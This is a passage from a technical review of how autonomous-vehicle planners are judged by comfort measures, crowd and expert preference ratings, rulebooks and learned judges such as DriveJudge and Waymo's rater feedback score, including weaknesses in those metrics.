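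Braking at 1.5 m/s² would count as "bad" on de Winkel's scale. But the passengers in the Golf could see the road, and a display showed them upcoming manoeuvres. De Winkel's participants had their eyes closed, and they said that not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable. Thresholds measured in one setting may therefore be too strict or too loose in another. Distracting the Golf's passengers with another activity made no difference to their comfort, though the track had no other traffic and each lap took only about four minutes.

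Engineers still need numerical limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, limit acceleration and jerk with nested profiles for public transport, normal driving and aggressive driving, each contained within the next. They apply the limits to the car's actual motion, which can differ from the motion its software commands. Their profiles allow harder braking than acceleration, on the grounds that people tolerate braking better, but de Winkel's participants on average tolerated it slightly less well.

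### Motion sickness and long rides

Peak acceleration says little about nausea, which builds up over time. The usual measure is the motion sickness dose value:

MSDV = √( ∫₀ᵀ a_w(t)² dt )

Here T is the length of the ride and a_w is the acceleration, with each frequency weighted by how strongly it contributes to sickness. If a_w stays at 0.3 m/s², the dose is 7.3 after ten minutes and 14.7 after forty, so a driving style that is harmless on a short trip can make someone ill on a long one.

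A related measure in the standard ISO 2631 averages weighted acceleration over the ride. Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* that a result below 0.315 m/s² counts as "not uncomfortable" and one above 2 m/s² as "extremely uncomfortable". They recorded three people driving two cars over 26 kilometres of road near Bilbao. The type of road strongly affected the measures, and driving style amplified or reduced that effect. Braking, accelerating and cornering caused far more discomfort than bumps, but ISO 2631's guidance on interpreting the sickness dose covers only vertical motion.

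An average also hides single jolts. In a study by de Winkel and colleagues, the ISO vibration measure explained a median of 24% of the variation in participants' ratings, while a model of how strongly people perceive each motion explained 64%. *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* adds that existing methods leave out what passengers can see and anticipate, which way they face, and how far they recline.

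Developers can calculate these measures without asking any passengers. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that its method had the best overall ride comfort of those compared, based on dose and jerk in simulated drives, although two others did better on one jerk score. These results don't show whether passengers would notice the difference.

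### Feedback from the seat

A questionnaire after the ride captures things that an accelerometer can't, such as fear that the car is too close to a truck, but it reduces the whole ride to one judgment. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people rated their comfort continuously while the researchers varied the driving style and the presence of a pedestrian. Comfort changed during each ride and generally rose again after the vehicle stopped, so a single score at the end could easily have missed the worst moment.

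Rating a ride continuously is tedious, so researchers would like to measure comfort from the body instead. In one study, software that analysed facial expressions failed to detect when people felt unsafe. The researchers also built a prediction model from vehicle motion and skin conductance. In *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort*, 60 people rode in an ordinary car while a trained driver imitated an automated car, and the researchers predicted comfort from how much the motion disturbed each passenger's posture.

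### Why video is a poor substitute

Most comparisons used to train or test planners come from people looking at a screen. If two cars brake for one second, one at 1 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s², their positions will then differ by half a metre and their speeds by 3.6 km/h, which a viewer could easily miss. On de Winkel's scale, the gentler braking is "so-so" and the harder braking is "very bad". De Winkel and colleagues note that people are poor at perceiving acceleration by sight, which they feel mainly through the inner ear and the pressure of the seat.

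Short clips can't show motion sickness either. At the same weighted acceleration of 0.3 m/s², a four-second clip reaches a motion sickness dose of only 0.6. The viewer is also watching the road, whereas a real passenger may be reading. In Horn's study, 15 of the 36 participants said they usually feel sick within five minutes if they read or use a phone on curved roads.

Video shows gaps, speeds and the order of events, which contribute to perceived safety. Basu's screen-based result is therefore reasonable evidence of how much room people want around the car, but weaker evidence of how hard they want it to brake. One of the 15 students, who had said beforehand that they enjoyed the feeling of motion, complained that it was missing.

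### Test drivers hurt by sudden braking

Hard braking can also injure people. In 2026, TechCrunch examined records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries to test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason.

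Zoox drivers said their cars stopped abruptly for road debris that didn't exist and when the automated system shut itself down. Some told TechCrunch that their test cars, modified Toyota Highlanders, were still braking too hard in July 2026. Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the miles driven. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026) notes that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles. The accounts show that these injuries happen, but without an injury rate per mile or a comparison with ordinary professional driving, they don't show whether the injuries are unusually common.

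Better preference data would not have prevented many of these stops. A car that detects a non-existent obstacle may brake exactly as people would want for a real one, and the error is in its perception. In another case that SlashGear describes, a Waymo car braked hard after detecting children in its path, and the test driver missed 175 days of work. A passenger rating only comfort would give that stop a low score, even if it was the right decision.

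Benchmarks separate comfort from safety too neatly. Failing the comfort check in EPDMS lowers the score by only 2 points out of 16, however hard the car brakes. Comfort experiments can't show how much more to penalize hard braking, because de Winkel's pulses peaked at 2 m/s² and Horn's braking at 1.5 m/s², and nobody could ethically test stops hard enough to cause whiplash. Sudden braking also endangers people outside the car. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles rear-ended two of its vehicles that had braked suddenly.

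The OSHA records cover only employees, so they don't show how often paying passengers experience the same kind of stop. Those passengers have less reason than a test driver to watch the road and brace themselves.

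## Crowd judgments set against written driving rules

A passenger can say that a car braked too hard, but may not know whether it should have swerved over the centre line instead. Engineers usually settle such questions with written rules, but on a busy road the rules often conflict. Helou and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional built the Reasonable Crowd dataset to find out how experienced drivers resolve these conflicts, and how often a predefined ranking of the rules matches their choices.

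### 92 scenarios and 40,560 answers

The researchers made 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They built some scenarios by hand and searched a traffic simulator's output for others that force a trade-off between rules. The average drive broke four of the 14 rules they tested, and about 4% of drives broke none. The surroundings were simple, with sunny weather, two small maps and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

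The annotators were 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They watched pairs of videos showing two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable drive. Each worker had a strong record on the site, reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and passed a test of easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair, which is enough to see how divided they were on each.

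### How a rulebook ranks two drives

The written rules took the form of a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the company nuTonomy described rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and the company used them in its self-driving cars. Each rule gives a drive a violation score, which is zero if the drive complies and higher for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds that the car spends above 45 km/h. Under a yes-or-no rule, a car that had to speed for a moment would get the same score whether or not it slowed down again.

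Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that A violates less. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, this means going down the list until the two drives' violation scores differ. The drive with the lower score on that rule is better, regardless of the rules further down.

Censi and colleagues work through a case in which a stationary vehicle blocks part of the lane. Getting past it has the highest priority, above both leaving enough space around it and staying in the lane.

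| Plan | Stuck behind the vehicle | Too close to it | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The car should cross the line if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and squeeze past within its lane if lane keeping ranks higher. If the rulebook leaves those two rules unordered, both ways of passing rank above staying behind, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they let developers choose the details that the people who wrote the rulebook don't care about.

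The Berkeley program used a weighted sum, in which enough extra speed could always make up for a smaller gap, whereas a rulebook ranks its rules so that no amount of progress makes up for even a slight violation of a higher one.

Experts who had not seen the crowd's answers wrote the rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested. Its first priority is avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles. Driving on the correct side of the road ranks above keeping clear of moving vehicles, and the speed limit and lane keeping are near the bottom. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because it doesn't rank space on the left against space on the right. For those pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree fitted to the crowd's answers.

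### How often the rules agreed with the crowd

Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into a score for each drive, and counted the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right choice. They compared the rulebook with models fitted to the answers, testing each model on scenarios it had not been trained on. All of them used the same 14 violation scores. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight, much like the reward functions in earlier sections. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, which usually makes it more accurate but harder to inspect.

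| Share of annotators who agreed | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Rulebook with decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 78.4% |

The rulebook did about as well as logistic regression, even though people wrote it without looking at the data. The 0.7-point gap between them is well within the variation between test runs. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall choice 84.1% of the time, slightly more often than the random forest did.

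Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, retested a rulebook on the same data and attributed much of its 20% disagreement with the crowd to the variability of human judgment. A model could still exceed 84.1%, because the labels record what the group favoured overall, and a model can match a group better than most of its members do. By a rough calculation from the vote counts, a single annotator's answer matches the majority only about 83% of the time because so many pairs split the annotators.

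The rulebook's errors in the bottom rows of the table are harder to excuse because they contradict nearly everyone. Where at least 90% of annotators agreed, the rulebook still picked the other drive in 13% of pairs. These roughly 100 pairs account for about a quarter of its errors. Where the annotators split almost evenly, no model did much better than chance, but those errors matter less because either choice would displease close to half of the annotators.

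The random forest's confidence in its choices correlated at 0.73 with how strongly the annotators agreed, although it had learned only which drive won each pair. A developer could therefore use low confidence to find questions people are likely to disagree on.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. For *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of driving styles, an auditor watched 240 one-minute recordings and checked labels that software had assigned by applying thresholds to sensor data. The auditor agreed with 93% of the labels overall and with every label for slowing down before a curve, but with only 84% of those for a large following distance. These figures compare one person's judgments with the software's labels, so they can't show how often two people would agree.

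### The pedestrian and the centre line

In one of the Motional pairs, the ego vehicle hits a car in one drive and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 chose the drive that hits the car. The other five may have misunderstood what they saw, since the videos did not always show collisions clearly. The rulebook also ranks hitting the car as less bad, but logistic regression and the random forest both picked the drive that hits the pedestrian.

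A weighted sum can easily produce this result because the collision scores grow with the severity of the impact. Suppose the fitted weight is 3 for hitting a pedestrian and 2 for hitting a vehicle. A pedestrian collision of severity 1 then gets a penalty of 3, while a vehicle collision of severity 2 gets a penalty of 4, so hitting the pedestrian comes out as the better option. Those weights might still fit most of the other pairs well. A random forest has no weights, but its design doesn't put pedestrians first either.

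Helou and colleagues considered weighting pairs with collisions more heavily during training, but noted that about 14% of pairs already contained a collision. Extra weight would only make the error less likely, whereas the rulebook rules it out as long as the software correctly recognizes what the car is about to hit.

Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference. Getting that one pair right would raise a model's accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, the same as getting a pair about lane position right. An authority comparing the models by accuracy alone would pick the random forest.

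Another pair shows a drawback of ranking rules in a strict order. In one drive, the ego vehicle passes much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks the close pass as better, however slight the straying is, because driving on the correct side has higher priority than keeping a safe distance. All 14 annotators preferred the drive that strays.

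Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data. An experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests caution. When they changed their rulebook to count a car as being on the wrong side only if its centre was there, thereby excusing all small incursions, agreement with the crowd fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. People presumably excuse a small incursion when the driver has a good reason for it, whereas a threshold applies regardless of the reason.

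### Repairing the rules

Several pairs suggested a problem with a rule itself rather than with its rank. All 14 annotators rejected a lane change made only to leave more room for pedestrians who were off the road, so the required distance was probably too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred passing a pedestrian slowly at close range to passing much faster from further away. The rule already required more space at higher speeds, but evidently not enough. The researchers also found that they had no rule about giving way at pedestrian crossings.

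Chang and colleagues sorted 19 rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups instead of the individual rules. They left progress and comfort out of this test because of limitations in the dataset. The resulting rulebook matched the crowd in 80.9% of pairs without training, and in 81.8% after they tuned its distances and other thresholds.

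They then fitted a separate order to each scenario, keeping the safety-critical rules at the top, and agreement rose to 85–86%. Part of the improvement over the default order is probably due to chance, because the researchers appear to have measured agreement on the same answers that they used to choose the order. They chose the best of 24 possible orders of the remaining four groups, with only about 18 pairs per scenario on average.

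One of the reordered scenarios does make sense, though. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default order favours restoring the clearance with an evasive move such as a lane change. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that other people cause.

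Censi and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for collisions. They gave a planner input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault, the planner stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster.

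A rulebook can make a vehicle accept a more severe crash to reduce its blame, and whoever writes the rulebook has to decide whether it should. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. Comparisons like those in the Reasonable Crowd could inform such a debate but not replace it. The annotators were paid to watch simulated videos, and all of them were drivers.

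A full rulebook is also difficult to order because of its size. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs to order. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups leaves 66 pairs of groups to order, plus any ordering needed within each group.

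A rulebook appeals to an authority mainly because engineers can name the rule that decided each choice. But which rule they name can depend on how the software defines another vehicle's position. When Chang and colleagues changed how the software decides whether another vehicle is in front, to the left or to the right, the rulebook's choice changed in only 23 pairs, while the deciding rule changed in 251. An authority would therefore have to review the definitions as well as the priorities.

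Data can also set the less important rules. Censi and colleagues propose learning details such as the minimum clearance from local driving. People would still write the safety rules and rank them above all others, so that even malicious data could not compromise safety. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) pursue a similar guarantee with formal logic in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*.

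### Switching rules off

Nvidia's DriveJudge does not rank driving rules by priority. A vision-language model selects which rules should count in each scene, and ordinary software then computes the score.

Sun and colleagues selected their clips of poorly scoring human driving from a collection of more than 300,000. Annotators said whether the driving was reasonable and briefly explained why. They labelled 10,732 segments, from which the researchers extracted the 33,577 two-second windows. The annotators approved of a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. They rejected one who stayed in the oncoming lane too long and another who got too close to pedestrians during a right turn.

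These answers don't say which rules apply, so the researchers inferred that. If annotators approved a drive and a rule gave it a low score, the training label for that rule is "off". In every other case the label is "on", which means that a drive the annotators rejected keeps all its rules. The model learns to predict these labels from camera images and a map-like view from above, answering "Useful" or "Questionable" for each of seven checks. The main formula is a weighted average of the checks that remain on:

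score = Σ(g × w × s) / Σ(g × w)

Each check has a score s between 0 and 1, a weight w, and a switch g that is 1 when the check is on and 0 when it is off. The full version includes only time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort in the weighted average. It then multiplies that average by g × s + (1 − g) for each of the checks on collisions, drivable area and direction of travel. This factor equals the check's score when the check is on and 1 when it is off.

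In the earlier example of a van stopped partly in the lane, suppose the weights are 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and comfort. With every check on, moving over to pass the van fails only lane keeping and scores 12/14, or 0.86, while waiting behind it with 70% of the possible progress scores 12.5/14, or 0.89. Turning lane keeping off gives the sensible choice, passing, the higher score of 12/12, or 1, against 10.5/12, or 0.88, for waiting.

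Cao and colleagues added a filter to EPDMS that excuses violations based on what the recorded driver did, and the evaluator that *CodeWAM* (2026) describes still uses it. This filter could excuse a planner for repeating one driver's mistake. Sun and colleagues improve on it by excusing a violation only when annotators approved of the driving, though they do not report how often annotators agreed with one another.

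### How well the judge does

The researchers tested DriveJudge on 1,083 windows, 23.3% of which were failures. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 giving a score directly, without extra training | 48.6% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% |
| Vision-language model trained to give a score directly | 68.7% |
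| DriveJudge, smaller version | 78.0% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9% |

Letting software measure distances and lane positions put the smaller DriveJudge about nine points ahead of the model that learned to give a score directly, presumably because vision-language models judge exact positions poorly. This is the most informative comparison. DriveJudge's 21-point lead over EPDMS is less informative because the researchers had selected clips in which the human driving scored badly on the same kind of rules. EPDMS was therefore bound to do poorly. The larger DriveJudge's plain accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 76.7% for calling every drive reasonable.

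Sun and colleagues also scored eight existing planners. All eight scored higher under DriveJudge (0.88 to 0.92) than under EPDMS (0.82 to 0.87), and the researchers suggest that fixed rules underestimate modern planners. But scores will usually rise when failed checks drop out of the average. Only two neighbouring planners swapped places in the ranking, so on this benchmark a developer choosing among the planners would learn little from DriveJudge.

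### Where the preference labels came from

In a separate test, DriveJudge had to pick the preferred drive in each of 862 pairs from DriveCritic. The larger version chose correctly in 82.8% of pairs, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic's own model. How well these results reflect human preferences depends on who supplied the labels. Song and colleagues describe three sources for their 5,730 pairs.

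| Part of the DriveCritic dataset | Pairs | Source of the preference label |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 1,166 | The paper's main author |
| Training pairs that differ only in progress | 1,938 | GPT-5 |
| Training pairs that trade lane keeping against progress | 2,626 | An assumption that the recorded human drive is better |

A person therefore labelled 20% of the pairs, all for testing, and none of the original training labels came from someone comparing the two drives. The researchers checked both shortcuts against the test set. GPT-5, following instructions they had condensed from the author's guideline, agreed with the author 82% of the time. The assumption about recorded drives held for 91.7% of the test pairs of that type. If the training pairs are similar, about one training label in eight contradicts what the author would have chosen.

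Song and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one annotator and did not measure agreement between raters. The annotator is an author with over five years of research experience in autonomous driving, but the Reasonable Crowd shows how often experienced drivers disagree. Sun and colleagues give a different account of the test labels, saying that GPT-4 produced them and humans verified them. They also reviewed the pairs by hand and removed those without a clear winner, cutting the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862 and the training set from 4,564 to 3,597. This gave the training labels some human review, but it also removed from the test the close calls on which people are most likely to disagree.

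Another weakness of DriveCritic's model, which a formula would not have, is that its choice can depend on which of the two drives is presented first. Swapping the order left its choice unchanged in only 81.8% of pairs.

### What keeps the collision check on

DriveJudge instructs its model that the collision and time-to-collision checks "should always be critical", but the formula doesn't enforce this. If a planned drive hits a pedestrian, the collision check returns zero, which makes the whole score zero. But if the model answers "Questionable" for that check, the factor becomes 1 and the collision no longer affects the multiplier. The time-to-collision check might still lower the score, but the model can disable that check too.

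The training labels can also turn off the collision check. The check scores a drive 0, 0.5 or 1, and the labelling procedure marks it "off" whenever annotators approved a drive that scored below 0.9. The check may have been wrong in some of these clips, for example because the software misplaced another vehicle. But the model still learns that collisions sometimes don't count, and has to infer from the images when to ignore them. In validation, it predicted at least one of the seven switches incorrectly in about 10% of samples.

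A subtler problem is that the model can apply different checks to two drives through the same scene, because the images it uses to choose the switches also show the planned drive. Suppose one car passes the stopped van and another waits, making only 40% of the possible progress, and annotators approve of both. The labels would switch off the lane-keeping check for the car that passes and the progress check for the car that waits, so both would get a perfect score. Such ties may help explain why the smaller model picked the preferred drive in just 58.8% of pairs after learning from these labels alone.

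Further training with reinforcement learning raised this to 80.6%. The model tries several of the 128 possible combinations of switches and earns a reward whenever the resulting scores put the preferred drive first, even if the combination switches off a rule that plainly applies. This training therefore does not make the switches a reliable explanation of the score.

DriveJudge misses some failures even with every switch on. None of its seven checks covers traffic lights, although one in EPDMS does. A car that runs a red light smoothly through an empty intersection can therefore score 1, even though annotators rejected a drive for running a red light. Even when the researchers set the switches using the annotators' own verdicts, the scores matched those verdicts only 93.8% of the time.

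The obvious fix is to keep the rulebook's collision check always on and let the model decide about lane keeping, progress and comfort. False alarms from the collision check would then count against good driving. That seems acceptable for a judge whose scores might one day train a planner. Sun and colleagues name this as a future use of DriveJudge, which they have tested only on recorded scenes.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related project, tried training a planner this way. The researchers trained a vision-language model to predict PDMS and two extra scores, one for following the navigation command and one for obeying red lights and solid lines. A simulator and fixed formulas produced most of the labels, and another vision-language model judged legality, so the labels contain no human preferences. The researchers then trained the same planner with different rewards and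 tested it in a closed-loop simulator.

| Reward during training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copying recorded driving only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS as the model predicts it | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS computed from fixed rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Computed PDMS plus the two extra scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Fixed rules worked better than the model's imitation of them, and adding learned scores to the fixed rules worked best. The model had trained on real roads rather than in this simulator, which may partly explain its disadvantage. The result is still evidence for adding learned judgments to measured rules rather than replacing the rules with them. However, passenger comfort fell by almost three quarters as the driving score rose, probably because PDMS gives comfort so little weight.

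## Waymo's expert ratings of rare driving situations

At the robotaxi company Waymo, raters scored three alternative trajectories in each scene from 0 to 10, whereas DriveJudge's annotators could only approve or reject a drive. The scenes were rare, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over near the car. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting benchmark, which is called Rare-E2E in the paper's later abstract for the conference CVPR 2026. Other researchers now train planners directly on these ratings.

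### Finding rare situations

The dataset has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, with views from eight cameras around the car. To find them, Waymo's software searched driving logs for situations such as cyclists losing control, vehicles cutting in and debris on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of all the miles searched. The rules of a 2025 competition, on Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page, list this share as 0.003%, probably by mistake.

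Waymo released 2,037 recordings for training and 479 for validation, and held back the last eight seconds of the other 1,505 for testing. It published the ratings for the validation recordings but keeps those for the test recordings secret. A planner receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight, and has to predict the car's position over the next five seconds.

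### How the raters score a trajectory

Raters first watch the whole recording and work out what the car should do. They then choose the critical moment, the earliest point at which the event is visible on camera. They are also told to pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. The planner's input therefore contains a hint, because it includes the car's recent speed, which will reflect any braking for a hazard that has already started.

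Next, a motion-prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then picks a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The raters keep three, at least one of which has to be good driving. The other two should show different behaviour, which may be worse.

The raters can step through the scene with each trajectory drawn on it and see what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it also gives them hindsight that no planner has. As in other replayed traffic, the other road users don't react to the car.

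Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and the raters deduct points for faults.

| Criterion | Typical fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or changing lanes without need | 1 |

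A trajectory that responds late and then brakes too suddenly gets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Raters may take off more when several faults combine.

These preference labels therefore partly record whether a trajectory follows Waymo's rules. Raters apply a list that Waymo wrote, and use their own judgment mainly to decide what counts as late, needless or hesitant. They aren't asked which trajectory they would rather ride in. Guan and colleagues warn that preference labels depend on the instructions raters receive and on how the scenario is framed. Waymo's instructions leave out courtesy, and the only aspect of comfort they cover is sudden braking.

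Song and colleagues objected that outsiders cannot know what separates a 7 from an 8 in Waymo's ratings. The published list of deductions only partly resolves this, since an 8 can mean one near miss or two minor faults. The standard deductions for dangerous faults are also surprisingly small. A collision lowers the rating by 2 points, the same as needless braking and hesitation combined. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest rating for a safe and feasible trajectory, yet a trajectory whose only fault is a collision would get an 8 under the standard deductions. Raters presumably use their discretion in such cases, but the published rule allows extra deductions only for combined faults. The rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested would rank a collision as worse than any amount of hesitation.

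### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A planner will almost never propose exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives a plan credit for being close to one of them. It compares positions at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead:

score = r × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here r is the rating of the nearby trajectory, and e is the plan's distance from it divided by the permitted distance. The formula calculates this ratio separately along the direction of travel and sideways, and uses the larger one. If e is 1 or less, the plan is inside the "trust region" and gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls tenfold each time e increases by 1.

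The limits are 4.0 metres lengthwise and 1.0 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. These apply when the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or faster. Below 1.4 m/s the limits are half as large, and between those speeds they increase linearly with speed.

Suppose a rater gave 10 to a trajectory that starts at 6.2 m/s and follows a slow construction vehicle. That speed is halfway between 1.4 and 11 m/s, so the scale is 0.75. A planner proposes the same manoeuvre but a little faster, with no sideways error.

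| Time | Lengthwise limit | Plan's error | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 4.0 × 0.75 = 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 1.50 | 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16 |
| 5 s | 7.2 × 0.75 = 5.4 m | 5.0 m | 0.93 | 10 |

The average is 6.58. Any average below 4 is raised to a floor of 4. A plan near a trajectory rated 10 reaches the floor once its error exceeds the limit by about 40% at both times, while 18% is enough near a trajectory rated 6. The benchmark averages the scores within each of 11 kinds of situation, then averages those 11 averages.

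Waymo describes one step of the scoring in two ways. Xu and colleagues use the highest score the plan would get from any of the three trajectories, while the competition rules use the rating of the closest one. The difference matters when trust regions overlap. For example, a plan inside the trust regions of trajectories rated 10 and 5, but closer to the one rated 5, gets 10 under the first version and 5 under the second.

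### What the score cannot detect

The formula checks only two moments, so it can miss faults that the raters would penalize. For example, a rated trajectory might keep a steady 12 m/s, while a plan matches it for 3 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed. At 5 seconds the plan is 6 metres behind, inside the 7.2-metre limit, so it gets full credit. De Winkel's participants called anything above about 2 m/s² "terrible", and a rater would deduct a point for needless sudden braking.

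The sideways limit is loose enough that a plan can hit a cyclist and still score 10. This would happen if the rated trajectory passed the cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare at the 5-second mark and the plan ran 1.6 metres closer. Waymo explains the generous lengthwise limit by the difficulty of judging depth from cameras, but that difficulty doesn't apply to sideways distance.

The reverse problem is that a good plan that nobody rated can get the minimum score, because the raters see only a sample of the possible manoeuvres and keep three. In one of Waymo's examples, the rated trajectories stay in the lane or change lanes, and a plan that drives fast between the two gets a 4. That plan may well deserve its score, but the formula would give a good plan in the same place the same score. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* includes milder cases, such as a car that loses points for passing a cyclist much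 more slowly than the trajectory rated 10, although the supplement describes the plans in this group as generally safe.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best planner tested had only 68% of its plans inside a trust region. The scores for the other 32% depend on how fast credit decays outside the region, a rate that the raters did not set.

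The floor also makes the average hard to interpret. A planner that scores 10 in 68% of scenes and 4 in the other 32% averages 8.08, close to the best published results. A planner that makes roughly two minor errors in every scene averages about the same. The difference would matter a great deal to an authority, especially since a 4 can mean either a crash or an unusual but harmless manoeuvre.

### Checking the ratings against other evidence

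Xu and colleagues first tested whether changes expected to improve a planner would raise its score. A simple planner built on Google's Gemini model scored 7.14 on an internal test. Training on the rare situations raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras to 7.30, and letting the planner sample several answers to 7.39. The score rose each time, as expected, but the gains were small.

They also compared the score with the average distance error, which the competition measures from the highest-rated trajectory, and found only a mild relation across 19 entries. This supports their case for a new measure, but it doesn't show which measure is right when the two give different results.

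The supplement reports a more direct test in a traffic simulator called Waymax. The car followed the rated trajectories while other road users reacted, and the simulator measured outcomes such as collisions, progress and leaving the road. The highest-rated trajectory was also the best in simulation 82% of the time. Choosing by distance error found the best one 51% of the time, and a random choice among three would find it 33% of the time.

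The experiment mostly tested a narrower claim than the supplement's conclusion that the score is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety. The car followed trajectories that people had rated, so the result supports the ratings but provides little evidence for the formula that extends them to new plans. The car also stuck to its trajectory instead of replanning as traffic reacted.

In the supplement, Waymo objects to the rule-based score PDMS because it needs exact positions for every hazard, which nobody can supply for a flock of birds, and because it penalizes a car for leaving the road to avoid a crash. The simulator's measures also include collisions and leaving the road, which is in some tension with this objection. So the raters may have been right in the 18% of cases where ratings and simulation disagreed.

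Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark itself is open-loop, and say that realistic sensor simulation would have cost too much computation.

### Planners trained on the ratings

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to predict recorded driving, using 83 hours from Japan and 11 hours from Waymo. They then trained it further on the 479 rated validation scenes, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward.

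The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the planner propose several trajectories for one scene and compares their scores. Suppose it proposes eight, of which two score 10, two score 7 and four score 4. The mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 2.49. Each trajectory's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.51 for a score of 10, +0.30 for a 7 and −0.90 for a 4. Training makes the trajectories with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight score 4, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the scene, even if some trajectories are much more dangerous than others.

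This second stage took 12 hours on four graphics processors and raised the score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99. Poutine came first in the 2025 competition, and its version without reinforcement learning also beat every other entry. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but has kept the leaderboard open.

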